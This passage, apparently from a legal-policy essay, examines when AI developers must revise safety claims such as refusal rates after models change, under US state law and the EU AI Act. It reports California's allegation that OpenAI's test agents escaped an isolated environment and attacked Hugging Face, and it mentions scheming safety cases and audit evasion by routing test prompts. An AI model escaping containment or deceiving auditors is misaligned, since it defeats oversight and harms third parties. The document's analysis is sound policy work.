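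New York may also be able to settle some of the open questions without new legislation. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules. The office might use them to define what counts as a substantial modification.

Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026. The act repeats California's triggers and good-faith exemption, but it also requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". That would make it easier for a researcher to compare a modified model's summary with the previous one.

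The Illinois duties start at different times. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 1, 2028 as the start date for frameworks and audits, a year after the law takes effect. The text sets no later date for transparency reports or the ban on false statements, so these seem to apply from 2027. If so, large developers will spend a year having to summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. This will make little difference to developers that already have a framework for California.

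This law differs from those of the other two states mainly in requiring audits. Every year, an outside auditor with no financial interest in the developer will check its compliance with the whole section on frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. The developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of what it has published, then publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. An auditor who sees both the January system card and the June decision to remove the filter is well placed to notice that they conflict, but would still have to decide what the good-faith exemption means.

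The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would avoid that difficulty by having an outside verifier report each year on whether a large developer's statements about catastrophic risk "are inconsistent with the findings" of the verifier's report. The verifier could flag an outdated sentence without deciding whether the company was honest when writing it.

The plainest duty to correct in New York's law covers information about the developer, not its models. A large developer must file a statement of its business names, addresses, owners and contacts, and renew it every two years or whenever there is a material change. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* lets the state fine a developer $1,000 for each day it "fails to correct false information". Illinois requires a similar statement, renewed every year or on a material change.

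All three states also require developers to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and California allows 15 days. A developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one, so a state could be left with an account that the company knows is incomplete. The European Code instead requires a signatory to update its report on an unresolved serious incident at least every four weeks, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

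The table compares the main updating rules.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Audience | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, transparency report | New or substantially modified model | Before or at deployment | Public | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| California SB 53, framework | Material modification of the framework | 30 days | Public | The same |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same two events as in California | The same as in California | Public | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one, large developers only |
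| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 (framework from 2028) | The same two events as in California | The same as in California | Public | The same as in New York |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 documentation | Relevant change to the documented information | None fixed for the update; normally 14 days to answer a downstream provider | AI Office and downstream providers | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
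| EU Code, Model Report | Justification for accepting the risk materially undermined | Before release of a deliberate change; otherwise a reasonable time | AI Office | The same, for a breach of the AI Act itself |
| EU Code, Model Report for the most capable models | Passage of time, with exceptions | Six months | AI Office | The same, for a breach of the AI Act itself |

### Enforcement and federal law

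In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois expressly bars private lawsuits under its act, and New York does the same. A customer misled by an outdated system card can complain to the state, as the Midas Project publicly did over GPT-5.3-Codex, but cannot enforce SB 53 themselves.

A customer may still have a claim under other law. New York's RAISE Act provides that its duties are "cumulative with" duties under other laws and do not limit existing rights. A developer could therefore comply with the act and still be liable to a customer for misrepresentation. The good-faith exemption would not protect the developer from that claim, because it applies only to the act's own ban on false statements.

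The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It enforces the AI Act, not the Code, which is voluntary. A company that hasn't signed the Code must still keep its documentation up to date under Article 53, but it can try to show compliance by other means. A company that has signed could still be found in breach of the Act, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

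The American laws could also lose force if the federal government replaced them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Canceling a state statute would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, so an executive order cannot do it alone. Crowell & Moring say another executive order establishes a voluntary regime for frontier models, which leaves the states' mandatory rules in place. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, the Daily Herald quoted him as saying that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass similar legislation.

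The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three state laws together set a de facto national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will offer those models in all three states.

The states have also allowed for possible federal rules. New York's office can accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of its own only for reporting safety incidents, so developers would still have to publish a transparency report when they substantially modify a model and a justification when they change their framework. Illinois would let a federal standard replace more of its act, but only if the standard also required independent audits.

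## How a developer would know that a revision is due

A developer can follow these rules only if it notices that a published statement has become untrue. The duty to update applies only if the change is material and the developer knows about it or is reckless about it. For statements about a model's behavior, both conditions usually depend on testing. A company that retrains a model can't tell whether, or how much, the model's refusals have changed until it runs the old test again.

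### From 20 failures to 45

Suppose again that a model refused 980 of 1,000 harmful test requests in March, and that the developer's system card gives its refusal rate as 98%. The developer retrains the model and repeats the test, and this time the model refuses 955. It now answers 45 of the harmful requests instead of 20. These failures are what a customer worries about, and they have more than doubled, although the refusal rate has fallen only to 95.5%.

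The developer first has to ask whether the model has really changed. Even an unchanged model might refuse 980 requests one day and 974 the next. The standard way to check is a two-proportion test, which compares the gap between two rates with the gap that chance would typically produce. The two runs together contain 1,935 refusals in 2,000 requests, or 96.75%. If both versions really refused at that rate, chance would typically separate two runs of this size by about 0.8 percentage points. Dividing the actual gap by that figure gives a number called z:

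z = (0.980 − 0.955) / √(0.9675 × 0.0325 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 3.15

Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if z is above 1.96. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed about once in 600 tries, so the developer should accept that the model has changed.

Suppose the developer had used only 200 requests, and the model refused 196 before the update and 191 after it. The rates are still 98% and 95.5%, but z is only about 1.4. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six, so the model may not have changed.

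The smaller test does not show that the model is as safe as it was. By the usual 95% margin of error, its results are consistent with anything from a one-point improvement to a six-point fall. If the refusal rate had truly dropped from 98% to 95.5%, a test with 200 requests would fail to show a significant difference about seven times in ten. To detect a drop of that size four times in five, the developer would need about 800 requests in each run.

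The calculation treats the two runs as separate random samples. A developer that uses the same requests both times can do better by comparing the results request by request. It can also run the test twice on the unchanged model to see how much the results vary on their own. Researchers often don't report how sensitive their tests are. Kaplan reviewed five studies of how models' behavior drifts and found that none stated its resolution, the smallest change it could have detected.

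### Significance is not materiality

A change can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. If the developer tested 100,000 requests and the refusal rate fell from 98% to 97.8%, z would again be about 3.1, but the drop would change few buyers' decisions.

A change can also matter without being statistically significant. Suppose 50 of the original 1,000 requests were about drug overdoses, and the model answered one of them before the update and five after it. That difference is not significant by the usual test (z is about 1.7), but a hospital that uses the model to answer patients' messages would still want to know about it. The developer therefore has good reason to run several hundred more overdose questions before the release. If the 25 extra failures were all about picking locks, the hospital probably wouldn't care, although the total would be the same.

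The US Supreme Court considered this distinction in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx sold a cold remedy called Zicam and had received reports that some users had lost their sense of smell. Investors sued because the company had not disclosed the reports. Matrixx argued that the reports could not be material unless there were enough of them to be statistically significant. The Court disagreed. According to WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Rejects "Bright-Line" Materiality Rule in Securities Cases*, the justices thought that such a rule would "artificially exclude information" that a reasonable investor would consider important, and that judges should look at the source, content and context of the reports.

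Brecher, in *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*, notes that the Court required "something more" than the mere existence of adverse reports to establish materiality. By the same reasoning, a developer would not have to revise a system card each time somebody posts a screenshot of a bad answer, but it might have to if the screenshot came from a toxicologist who could reproduce the answer.

### A test and a tolerance for each claim

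A developer could make this routine by listing the standing claims in its documents and giving each one a test and a tolerance, which is the amount of change the developer will accept before revising the claim. The table does this for four invented claims.

| Claim | Test | When the developer must act |
|---|---|---|
| "The model refuses 98% of harmful requests" | Rerun the 1,000 requests and count failures in each category | It can't show that the rate has fallen by less than 3 points, or failures in a serious category rise |
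| "All outputs pass through a filter" | Send marked requests through every product and check the filter's logs | Any output misses the filter |
| "The model cannot carry out a multi-stage cyberattack" | Repeat the exercises with the newest tools and the highest reasoning effort on sale | The model completes an attack |
| "We judge the risk to be low" | A named executive rereads the published reasons | A reason no longer holds |

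The developer should set the tolerances before it sees any results, because otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever it finds. It would then test every claim on the list before each release, even those that seem unrelated to the change, since training on one subject can alter behavior in another.

Checking claims separately matters because an average can stay the same while its parts change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a hosted model's answers to moral questions in June and August. The model's name had not changed, but one component of its bias had halved while a related one was unchanged, so a single summary score could have missed the drift. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a trial of several Claude models in which database and login code stayed stable across models, but tasks that required a particular data format often went wrong. The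 trial was small and manual, so it shows that such differences occur but not how common they are.

A long list of tests will produce false alarms. If a developer checks 100 claims and treats every result that is statistically significant at the 5% level as a change, about five claims will fail by chance even if the model has not changed. The developer should therefore repeat a failed test with fresh requests and a larger sample. If the claim fails again, the developer should fix the model or revise the claim before the release.

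The developer also has to decide whether an inconclusive test result counts for or against a revision. An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that nothing has changed, which favors a company that tests very little. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard called non-inferiority, under which the developer must show, with a stated level of confidence, that the new version is no worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Suppose the margin is 3 points. The test with 1,000 requests found a fall of 2.5 points, but the true fall could be as large as 4, so the developer has not yet met the standard. With only 200 requests, the true fall could be as large as 6 points, so the developer gains nothing by running the smaller test.

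The margin can be too generous. Lee and colleagues apply their method to a system that helps officials score bids for government contracts. Pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and a human paired with the AI was inconsistent 2.8% of the time. That is a good result, but the margin was 5%, which is more than the human reviewers' total rate of inconsistency. A customer who is told that a model stayed within the margin should ask how large the margin was before feeling reassured.

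The tests on the list will miss some changes, as OpenAI's tests did when it updated GPT-4o without a required test for flattery. The developer therefore has to watch how people use the model. It can review samples of conversations where its privacy rules allow, sort complaints by the claim they cast doubt on, and read what outside researchers publish. Somebody then has to work out which statements in the documents are affected. An engineer who loosens a filter may never have read the card, so the release process could require the engineer to look up the sentences that mention the filter.

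Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger for disclosing a change or testing again: a change in what the system can do, drift in how it behaves, and a change to one of its components. The third is the easiest to apply because a developer knows without testing that it has replaced a filter, but it would also set off many reviews that find nothing.

### Change control plans and living safety cases

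Makers of medical devices already use a procedure of this kind. In its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how a company can get advance approval for changes to a device that uses AI. The company describes the planned changes, how it will develop and test them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews this plan along with the device, and the company can then make those changes without applying again for each one.

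Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, and plans to retrain it every year on images from new scanners. In its plan, the company says it will test each version on 2,000 scans kept out of the training data and release it only if it detects at least 95% of the strokes. If the company wants the software to look for tumors as well, it has to make a new submission, because changes under a plan must stay within the device's intended use, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025).

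Even with the plan, the developer still needs to tell users about changes. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* reports that the guidance also covers labeling. A doctor who relies on the stroke software needs to know its version and how well it works. The guidance is not legally binding, but a company that ignores it risks a slower review.

The comparison with general-purpose models is imperfect. The stroke software does one task, but people use Claude or ChatGPT for thousands, and no developer could predict how an update would affect them all. A developer could much more easily predict which of its published claims an update might affect, so the list of claims could serve the same purpose as the device's intended use. A bigger difference is that the FDA can reject a company's tolerance as too loose, while AI developers mostly choose their own. Developers that sign the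 EU's Code of Practice, however, must show the AI Office the conditions that would undermine their case for accepting a model's risks.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers developed the method for systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants, whose designs change slowly. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) calls building one for AI "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification", because attackers find new methods and the models keep changing.

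Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at Australia's national science agency, set out the argument a developer would have to make after each update. Its main claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer supports this by showing that it followed its procedure for making changes, that the new version does not do significantly worse than the old one on safety tests, and that its ongoing measurements are within limits it declared in advance. Each piece of evidence is dated and linked to the version it describes. A developer that kept these records would have little trouble finding the sentences in its system card that needed revision.

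Published safety cases don't yet meet this standard. Google DeepMind published one arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how long a safety case is valid and why.

The reviewers' reason applies to many statements about what a model can't do. DeepMind's argument depended partly on the model's limited awareness of its own situation, but that awareness also makes a model more useful, so the company was probably improving it. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state in the safety case what observed behavior would invalidate it. A developer that has written this down will find it harder to claim later that it didn't realize the old conclusion no longer held.

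### What outsiders can detect

Outsiders can sometimes tell that a model has changed even if the developer says nothing. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) described an early method in *Model Equality Testing*. They sent about 25 prompts to both a commercial service and a reference copy of the model, and collected about ten answers to each prompt from both. They then counted how often two answers had the same piece of text in the same position. If the service's answers differ from the reference answers more than the answers within each group differ from one another, the two models are probably different.

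The method had a median detection rate of 77.4% in simulations with typical alterations, such as storing the weights less precisely to save money. Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of the services gave answers that did not match those from the weights Meta had released. Nobody outside the company has a reference copy of a closed model such as Claude, so outsiders have to compare its current answers with its earlier ones.

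Newer methods are cheap enough to run every hour. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) sends a model only the letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. Those probabilities shift slightly when almost anything about the model changes, even after a single step of fine-tuning. At the prices used in the paper, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues.

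Researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them in the 19 services that OpenAI ran. Almost all the suspected changes affected models with openly available weights, where customers might have expected the most stability. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not answer and two said they could not share details.

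Fewer than a quarter of the services checked reveal the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect changes without them. The method uses prompts for which two possible first words are almost exactly tied, so that an unchanged model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the model starts giving the same word every time. Over 23 days of monitoring, 8 of 53 services showed lasting changes. One provider confirmed in its public changelog that it had started sending requests for one model to an entirely different one.

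These methods can show that something changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. A single step of fine-tuning would leave almost every sentence in a system card true. To find out whether a particular claim still holds, someone has to repeat the test behind it.

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated a bias experiment over 13 months. He had models decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Of the four models he tested in September 2025, only one was still available to him under the same name a year later. It still favored founders from elite universities, but the preference was about four fifths as strong as before.

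That result suggests that one finding of an audit can go out of date while another stays true. The model still favored elite graduates, but the figure was no longer accurate, so a developer that had published both would have needed to revise only the figure. Facchini recommends repeating an audit when the model changes instead of at fixed intervals. New York City, by contrast, lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, and he found no provider that promised a year's notice of changes.

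*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could also defeat an outside test by recognizing the test prompts and sending only those to the original model. Passing the test is weak evidence in any case. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the method of Gao and colleagues to test companies that resell access to well-known models, and cautions that a pass does not certify that the reseller is serving the real model, because it covers only the prompts in the test. Six of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied also had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or might discourage outsiders from evaluating the models.

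Detection by outsiders is therefore a poor substitute for the developer's own tests, but it can affect what the developer knows. Suppose a researcher emails the developer that its model changed on June 3 and now answers overdose questions it used to refuse. If the developer ignores the email and leaves the 98% figure on its sales page, it can no longer say it had no reason to doubt the figure.

### The developer that did not look

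A developer that never checked a statement may not know it is false. Whether the law treats this as an honest mistake depends on why the developer didn't check.

Recklessness is enough for fraud, but it requires more than carelessness. In securities cases, courts usually look for an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a danger of misleading people, which the speaker either knew about or could not have missed.

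Willful blindness is closer to actual knowledge. It requires that a defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. In the leading American case, *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a Hong Kong company called Pentalpha had copied a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him about the copying, and he found no problem. The Supreme Court held that Pentalpha could not use the ignorance it had arranged as a defense. Day Pitney, a law firm, quotes the traditional reason for the rule, that people who behave this way are "just as culpable as those who have actual knowledge".

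This was a patent case. Fraud claims can often succeed on recklessness alone, so willful blindness would matter most under rules that require actual knowledge, such as section 551 of the Restatement.

Suppose a developer retrains a model and leaves the 98% refusal rate in the model's card. If its staff had no reason to think the training would affect refusals and nobody thought of rerunning the test, the developer was careless at most. But researchers have warned since 2023 that even harmless training data can weaken refusals, so a large AI company would struggle to claim it had never considered the risk. If its engineers knew of the risk, had the test ready and skipped it while the sales team went on quoting 98%, a court could well find recklessness. It would be willful blindness if an engineer reported that the new version seemed much too compliant and a manager told him to postpone the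 refusal test until after the launch to avoid having a bad result on file.

A developer that hasn't checked for a problem can make its position worse by implying that it has. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright Line Test for Materiality* describes a press release in which Matrixx suggested that studies had confirmed Zicam did not cause a loss of smell, when the company had run no studies on the question. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws* notes that the Court found enough in the investors' complaint to infer that Matrixx had kept quiet about the reports intentionally or with deliberate recklessness. An AI developer that writes "we have seen no evidence that the update affected safety" without having tested the update runs a similar risk, because the sentence may be literally true but readers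 will assume that the developer looked for evidence.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A court may soon consider some of these questions. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state, about 700 AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days.

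The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and with constant oversight, and that its assurances about safeguards were misleading. It says that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped from the test environment. It also says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

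No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and deal with the problem (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a fuller version of the company's statement, which said OpenAI had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards.

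The words "ignored or missed" cover two different states of mind. If OpenAI's staff saw the signs and carried on, the company either knew its assurances were no longer true or was reckless about whether they were. If the signs sat in logs that nobody read, it may only have been careless. California may not have to prove which it was, because it is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. "Fraudulent" is broader under that law than in an ordinary fraud case, since the state only has to show that a practice is likely to deceive the public. The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the state also wants court orders and the return of any profits from the alleged violations.

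It is also unclear whether this would be a failure to update or a failure to correct. If OpenAI's test environment was never secure enough to justify its assurances, they were wrong from the start. If the environment contained earlier models well and OpenAI then used it for models that were much better at hacking, the assurances could have been true when OpenAI gave them and become untrue as the models improved. The state mostly argues that they were wrong from the start, alleging that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and went ahead despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

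The assurances described how OpenAI ran its experiments, so a refusal test, which checks how a released model answers questions, would not have revealed the problem. The right test for "constant oversight" would have been a drill in which someone deliberately breaks out of the environment and the company measures how long its staff take to notice.

### Whether ignorance pays

If a developer is liable only for what it knows, it may be safer not to check whether its documentation is still accurate. Suppose two developers make the same update. One reruns its refusal test, counts 955 refusals and now has to revise its card. The other doesn't rerun the test and keeps advertising 98%. Under a rule based on knowledge alone, the first developer would be liable if it delayed the revision and the second would not, although their customers would be equally misinformed.

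California's suit gives some reason to worry that keeping good records can hurt a developer. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports the state's claim that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state is now using the larger number against OpenAI, which would have had fewer incidents to admit if it had kept poorer records.

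Other pressures weaken this incentive. Developers need test results to sell their models and to avoid embarrassing failures, and a good result is useful evidence if someone sues. The rules on recklessness and willful blindness already apply to a developer that suspects a problem and avoids checking. Consumer laws such as California's can apply to a misleading claim regardless of what the developer knew. The EU's Code also requires its signatories to monitor their models after release.

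A developer may simply be careless and fail to learn that its claim is no longer true. One fair solution would be to treat the developer as knowing whatever it would have learned by repeating the test it cited for the original claim. The developer already has the test and knows that it has changed the model, and a test of about 1,000 automated requests costs very little to run. Bigwood was inclined to hold speakers responsible for facts they ought to have known, and this rule would be a modest version of that idea.

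Some tests are too slow or expensive to repeat after every small update, such as a trial in which biologists spend weeks trying to get dangerous help from a model. The developer could instead note beside the old result that it has not repeated the trial since, say, the June update, so that customers who depend on the result can ask for a new trial or take precautions.

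## When someone else changes the model

A developer that retrains its own model at least knows it has done so. But a customer may train the model on its own data, a hobbyist may alter downloaded weights, or a supplier may replace the model inside another company's product. The person who wrote the documentation, the person who knows the model has changed, and the person who can reach the readers may then all be different.

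### Three cases

In each of these invented cases, the original developer reported in its system card that the model refuses 98% of harmful requests.

| Case | Who made the statement | Who knows of the change | Who can reach the readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital fine-tunes the model through the developer's service | The developer, about the original model, and the hospital, about its assistant | Both, though neither knows the effect without a test | The developer can reach the hospital, and the hospital can reach its staff and patients |
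| A stranger alters downloadable weights and republishes them with the original card | The stranger, about his version | The stranger | The stranger and the platform |
| A firm builds a tutoring app on an alias, which the provider then updates | The provider, about the model, and the firm, about its app | The provider | The provider can reach the firm, and the firm can reach its schools |

The hospital trains the model on its old discharge notes. The developer's 98% is still true of the model it tested, so the developer has nothing to update. But the hospital has told its doctors that the assistant won't answer questions about lethal doses, and that may no longer be true. The hospital made that statement and chose the training, so it should check the statement and revise it if necessary.

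The developer ran the training on its own machines, so it could still help by repeating its refusal test on the hospital's version before the hospital starts using it. If the developer advertised its fine-tuning service with the 98% figure, that would be a half-truth from the start, because a buyer would expect the figure to describe the model after training.

In the second case, the stranger trains the weights on role-playing chats and posts the result with the developer's card pasted in. He is telling readers that *his* model refuses 98% of harmful requests. If the training weakened its refusals, that claim was false when he posted it, and he should correct it. It is doubtful that anyone could sue him, because he gave the model away and section 551 of the Restatement covers only parties to a business transaction. A fraud claim would require at least recklessness, which is conceivable if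 he knew that fine-tuning can weaken refusals and didn't test whether it had.

The developer has said nothing about the stranger's model and has probably never heard of it, much like Bigwood's golfer who can't see the other player. If someone emails the developer to say that thousands of people are downloading the altered version because they trust the developer's safety figures, a court might well still find no duty, since the developer's own statement is still true. But the developer could ask the platform to act, or could post a warning in the discussion section of the model's page, and there seems to be no good reason not to.

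The tutoring firm has told schools that its app won't write pupils' essays for them. One night the provider points the alias at a new snapshot, which readily writes essays. Like the man whose car was under the tree, the firm did nothing to make its statement false and doesn't know that it is. But unlike him, the firm chose an arrangement in which the model was certain to change. It could have looked for a fixed snapshot or run a short test every morning.

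The provider knows when it changes the model, so it can tell the firm, preferably some days in advance. The firm can then test its own claims and warn the schools if any claim fails. The provider can't tell the schools anything useful itself, because it doesn't know what the firm promised them about essays. It also has to check that its own card is still accurate.

### What EU law asks of a modifier

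A downstream modifier is a person or company that fine-tunes or otherwise alters a model someone else developed. Article 53 of the AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose model to document it, but the Act doesn't specify when a modifier becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a modifier becomes one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

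A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its modification, including any new training data, and can do so by adding to the existing documentation. If the original model posed a systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risk. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

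When a provider changes its own model, the European Commission treats the result as the same model, and the provider must keep the documentation up to date for as long as the model exists. This applies to the tutoring firm's supplier. The Code of Practice left some doubt about whether the firm would have to ask for the new documentation, but according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must make it available "proactively". The Commission does not say whether that means sending every revision to every customer.

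The hospital's case is harder to classify. The Commission decides case by case whether the original provider or the customer made a modification, and says that control of the weights may be an important factor when a customer fine-tunes through a developer's service. Here the developer controls the weights, which suggests that it made the modification. But it did the training for the hospital, with the hospital's data. If every such job counted as the developer's modification, the developer might have to document thousands of customers' private versions, which the Commission is very unlikely to have wanted.

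The one-third threshold appears to still stand in December 2026. The EU amended the AI Act this year, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, now gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The known delays concern high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or policing, and Article 53 has applied since August 2025. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes later guidance under which obligations may also shift with "operational control over the resulting system". The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the Commission has said it may change its approach as the technology develops.

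### On either side of the threshold

Suppose the hospital starts with a model that has 8 billion weights and that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per weight per token:

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

The Commission's indicative threshold is a third of the original model's training compute, which in this case is 2.4 × 10²³ operations. The hospital fine-tunes the model on 20,000 discharge notes of about 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, for a total of 60 million tokens. This takes about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 83,000 times less than the threshold. Under the Commission's test, the hospital is therefore not the provider of a new model and owes no documentation under Article 53.

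Suppose a company trains the same model on 6 trillion tokens of new text, to teach it medicine and a dozen more languages. This takes about 2.9 × 10²³ operations, or 40% of the compute used in the original training. If the company puts the new model on the European market, it should expect the Commission to treat it as a provider. It would have to document the new data and how it trained and tested the model, but not the 15 trillion tokens used in the original training.

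A customer of a closed model usually doesn't know how much computation went into training it. If the customer can't estimate the figure either, and the model poses a systemic risk, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations instead. That is more than four times all the computation used to train the model in this example, so nobody will reach it by accident. The Commission says that few modifications may qualify at present and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking".

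### Whether compute is a good proxy

The Commission admits that training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. But compute is fairly easy to estimate, and a high threshold rightly spares people who make small changes, such as fine-tuning a model to write poetry, from heavy compliance work.

Compute is a reasonable guide to how much a model has learned, but it doesn't reliably show whether the model still refuses harmful requests, since even a small fine-tune can weaken refusals. Writing from the point of view of compliance staff, Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) warn in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that the compute threshold may miss modifications that use little compute but substantially change a model's risks, and that modifiers may struggle to calculate the threshold without information from the original provider.

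The one-third figure is only an indication, so the Commission could still treat a modification that used little compute as significant. If someone used a few hundred examples to remove the refusals from a model capable of helping with biological weapons, the systemic risk would clearly have changed. The hospital's modification would probably still not count as significant. An assistant that has started answering questions about lethal doses is no more general or capable than before, and the danger to one hospital's patients is not a systemic risk in the Act's sense. A better measure of compute would not help customers like this, because the legal test is about changes in generality, capability or systemic risk.

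The guidelines also don't say whether one modifier's small changes add up over time. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes this gap and advises companies to keep a running total. Changes made by a chain of different modifiers are even harder to count, since each modifier may use far less than a third of the original computation while the final model behaves quite differently from the first.

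### Below the threshold

Orrick sees a risk that nobody will update the documentation after a smaller modification. It reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider stays responsible, even for a change it didn't make, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name. Yet the Act doesn't oblige the modifier to tell the original provider anything. Orrick therefore suggests that providers use contracts to require modifiers to report their modifications, allow audits of them, and compensate the provider for any fines.

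A contract of this kind could work for the hospital, but it would do little about a stranger who downloads freely available model weights. A developer that restricts how people may modify its model can also lose the Act's exemption for open-source models. It would also be unreasonable to make the developer document changes it cannot discover. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes continuing uncertainty over whether some modified models fall outside the rules altogether.

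One could divide the documentation by who controls what. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), which turns the Act's requirements into checks that software can run, has the company that fine-tunes a model document its own training data and rely on the original provider for the rest. This is sensible for data, since a hospital can't describe 15 trillion tokens it has never seen. It works less well for safety results. Even if the developer accurately documents the original model and the hospital accurately documents the discharge notes it trained on, neither document would contain the fine-tuned model's refusal rate, which someone has to measure by testing that model.

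### What happens to documentation on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) measures how documentation changes as people modify and share models. It covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, 67% of which had a model card, and traces which models descended from which. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 descendants over five generations.

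On average, the original model's card was about twice as long as the derived model's, a difference of some 5,000 characters. About 30% of derived models had cards containing "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". This suggests that someone who modifies a model is more likely to publish a shorter card, sometimes written largely by the training software, than to copy the whole original card.

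A short card is less likely to contain a false safety claim, but it may send readers back to the original model's card. Hugging Face records which model a fine-tuned version came from, so readers who find no safety results can easily look them up on the parent's page. They then have to know for themselves that those results may not apply to the fine-tuned version. Laufer and colleagues measured the length of the cards but not which statements survived, so their figures can't show how often a refusal rate or a warning disappears.

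Legal terms get lost as well. The license changed in 15% of about 320,000 cases where one model was derived from another. The license for Google's Gemma models restricts some uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include a copy of it. People who modified Gemma models most often replaced this license with the Apache 2.0 or MIT license, neither of which has such provisions. If a developer put a safety warning in its license, the warning would often not reach later users.

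*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face went to models that had been modified at least twice.

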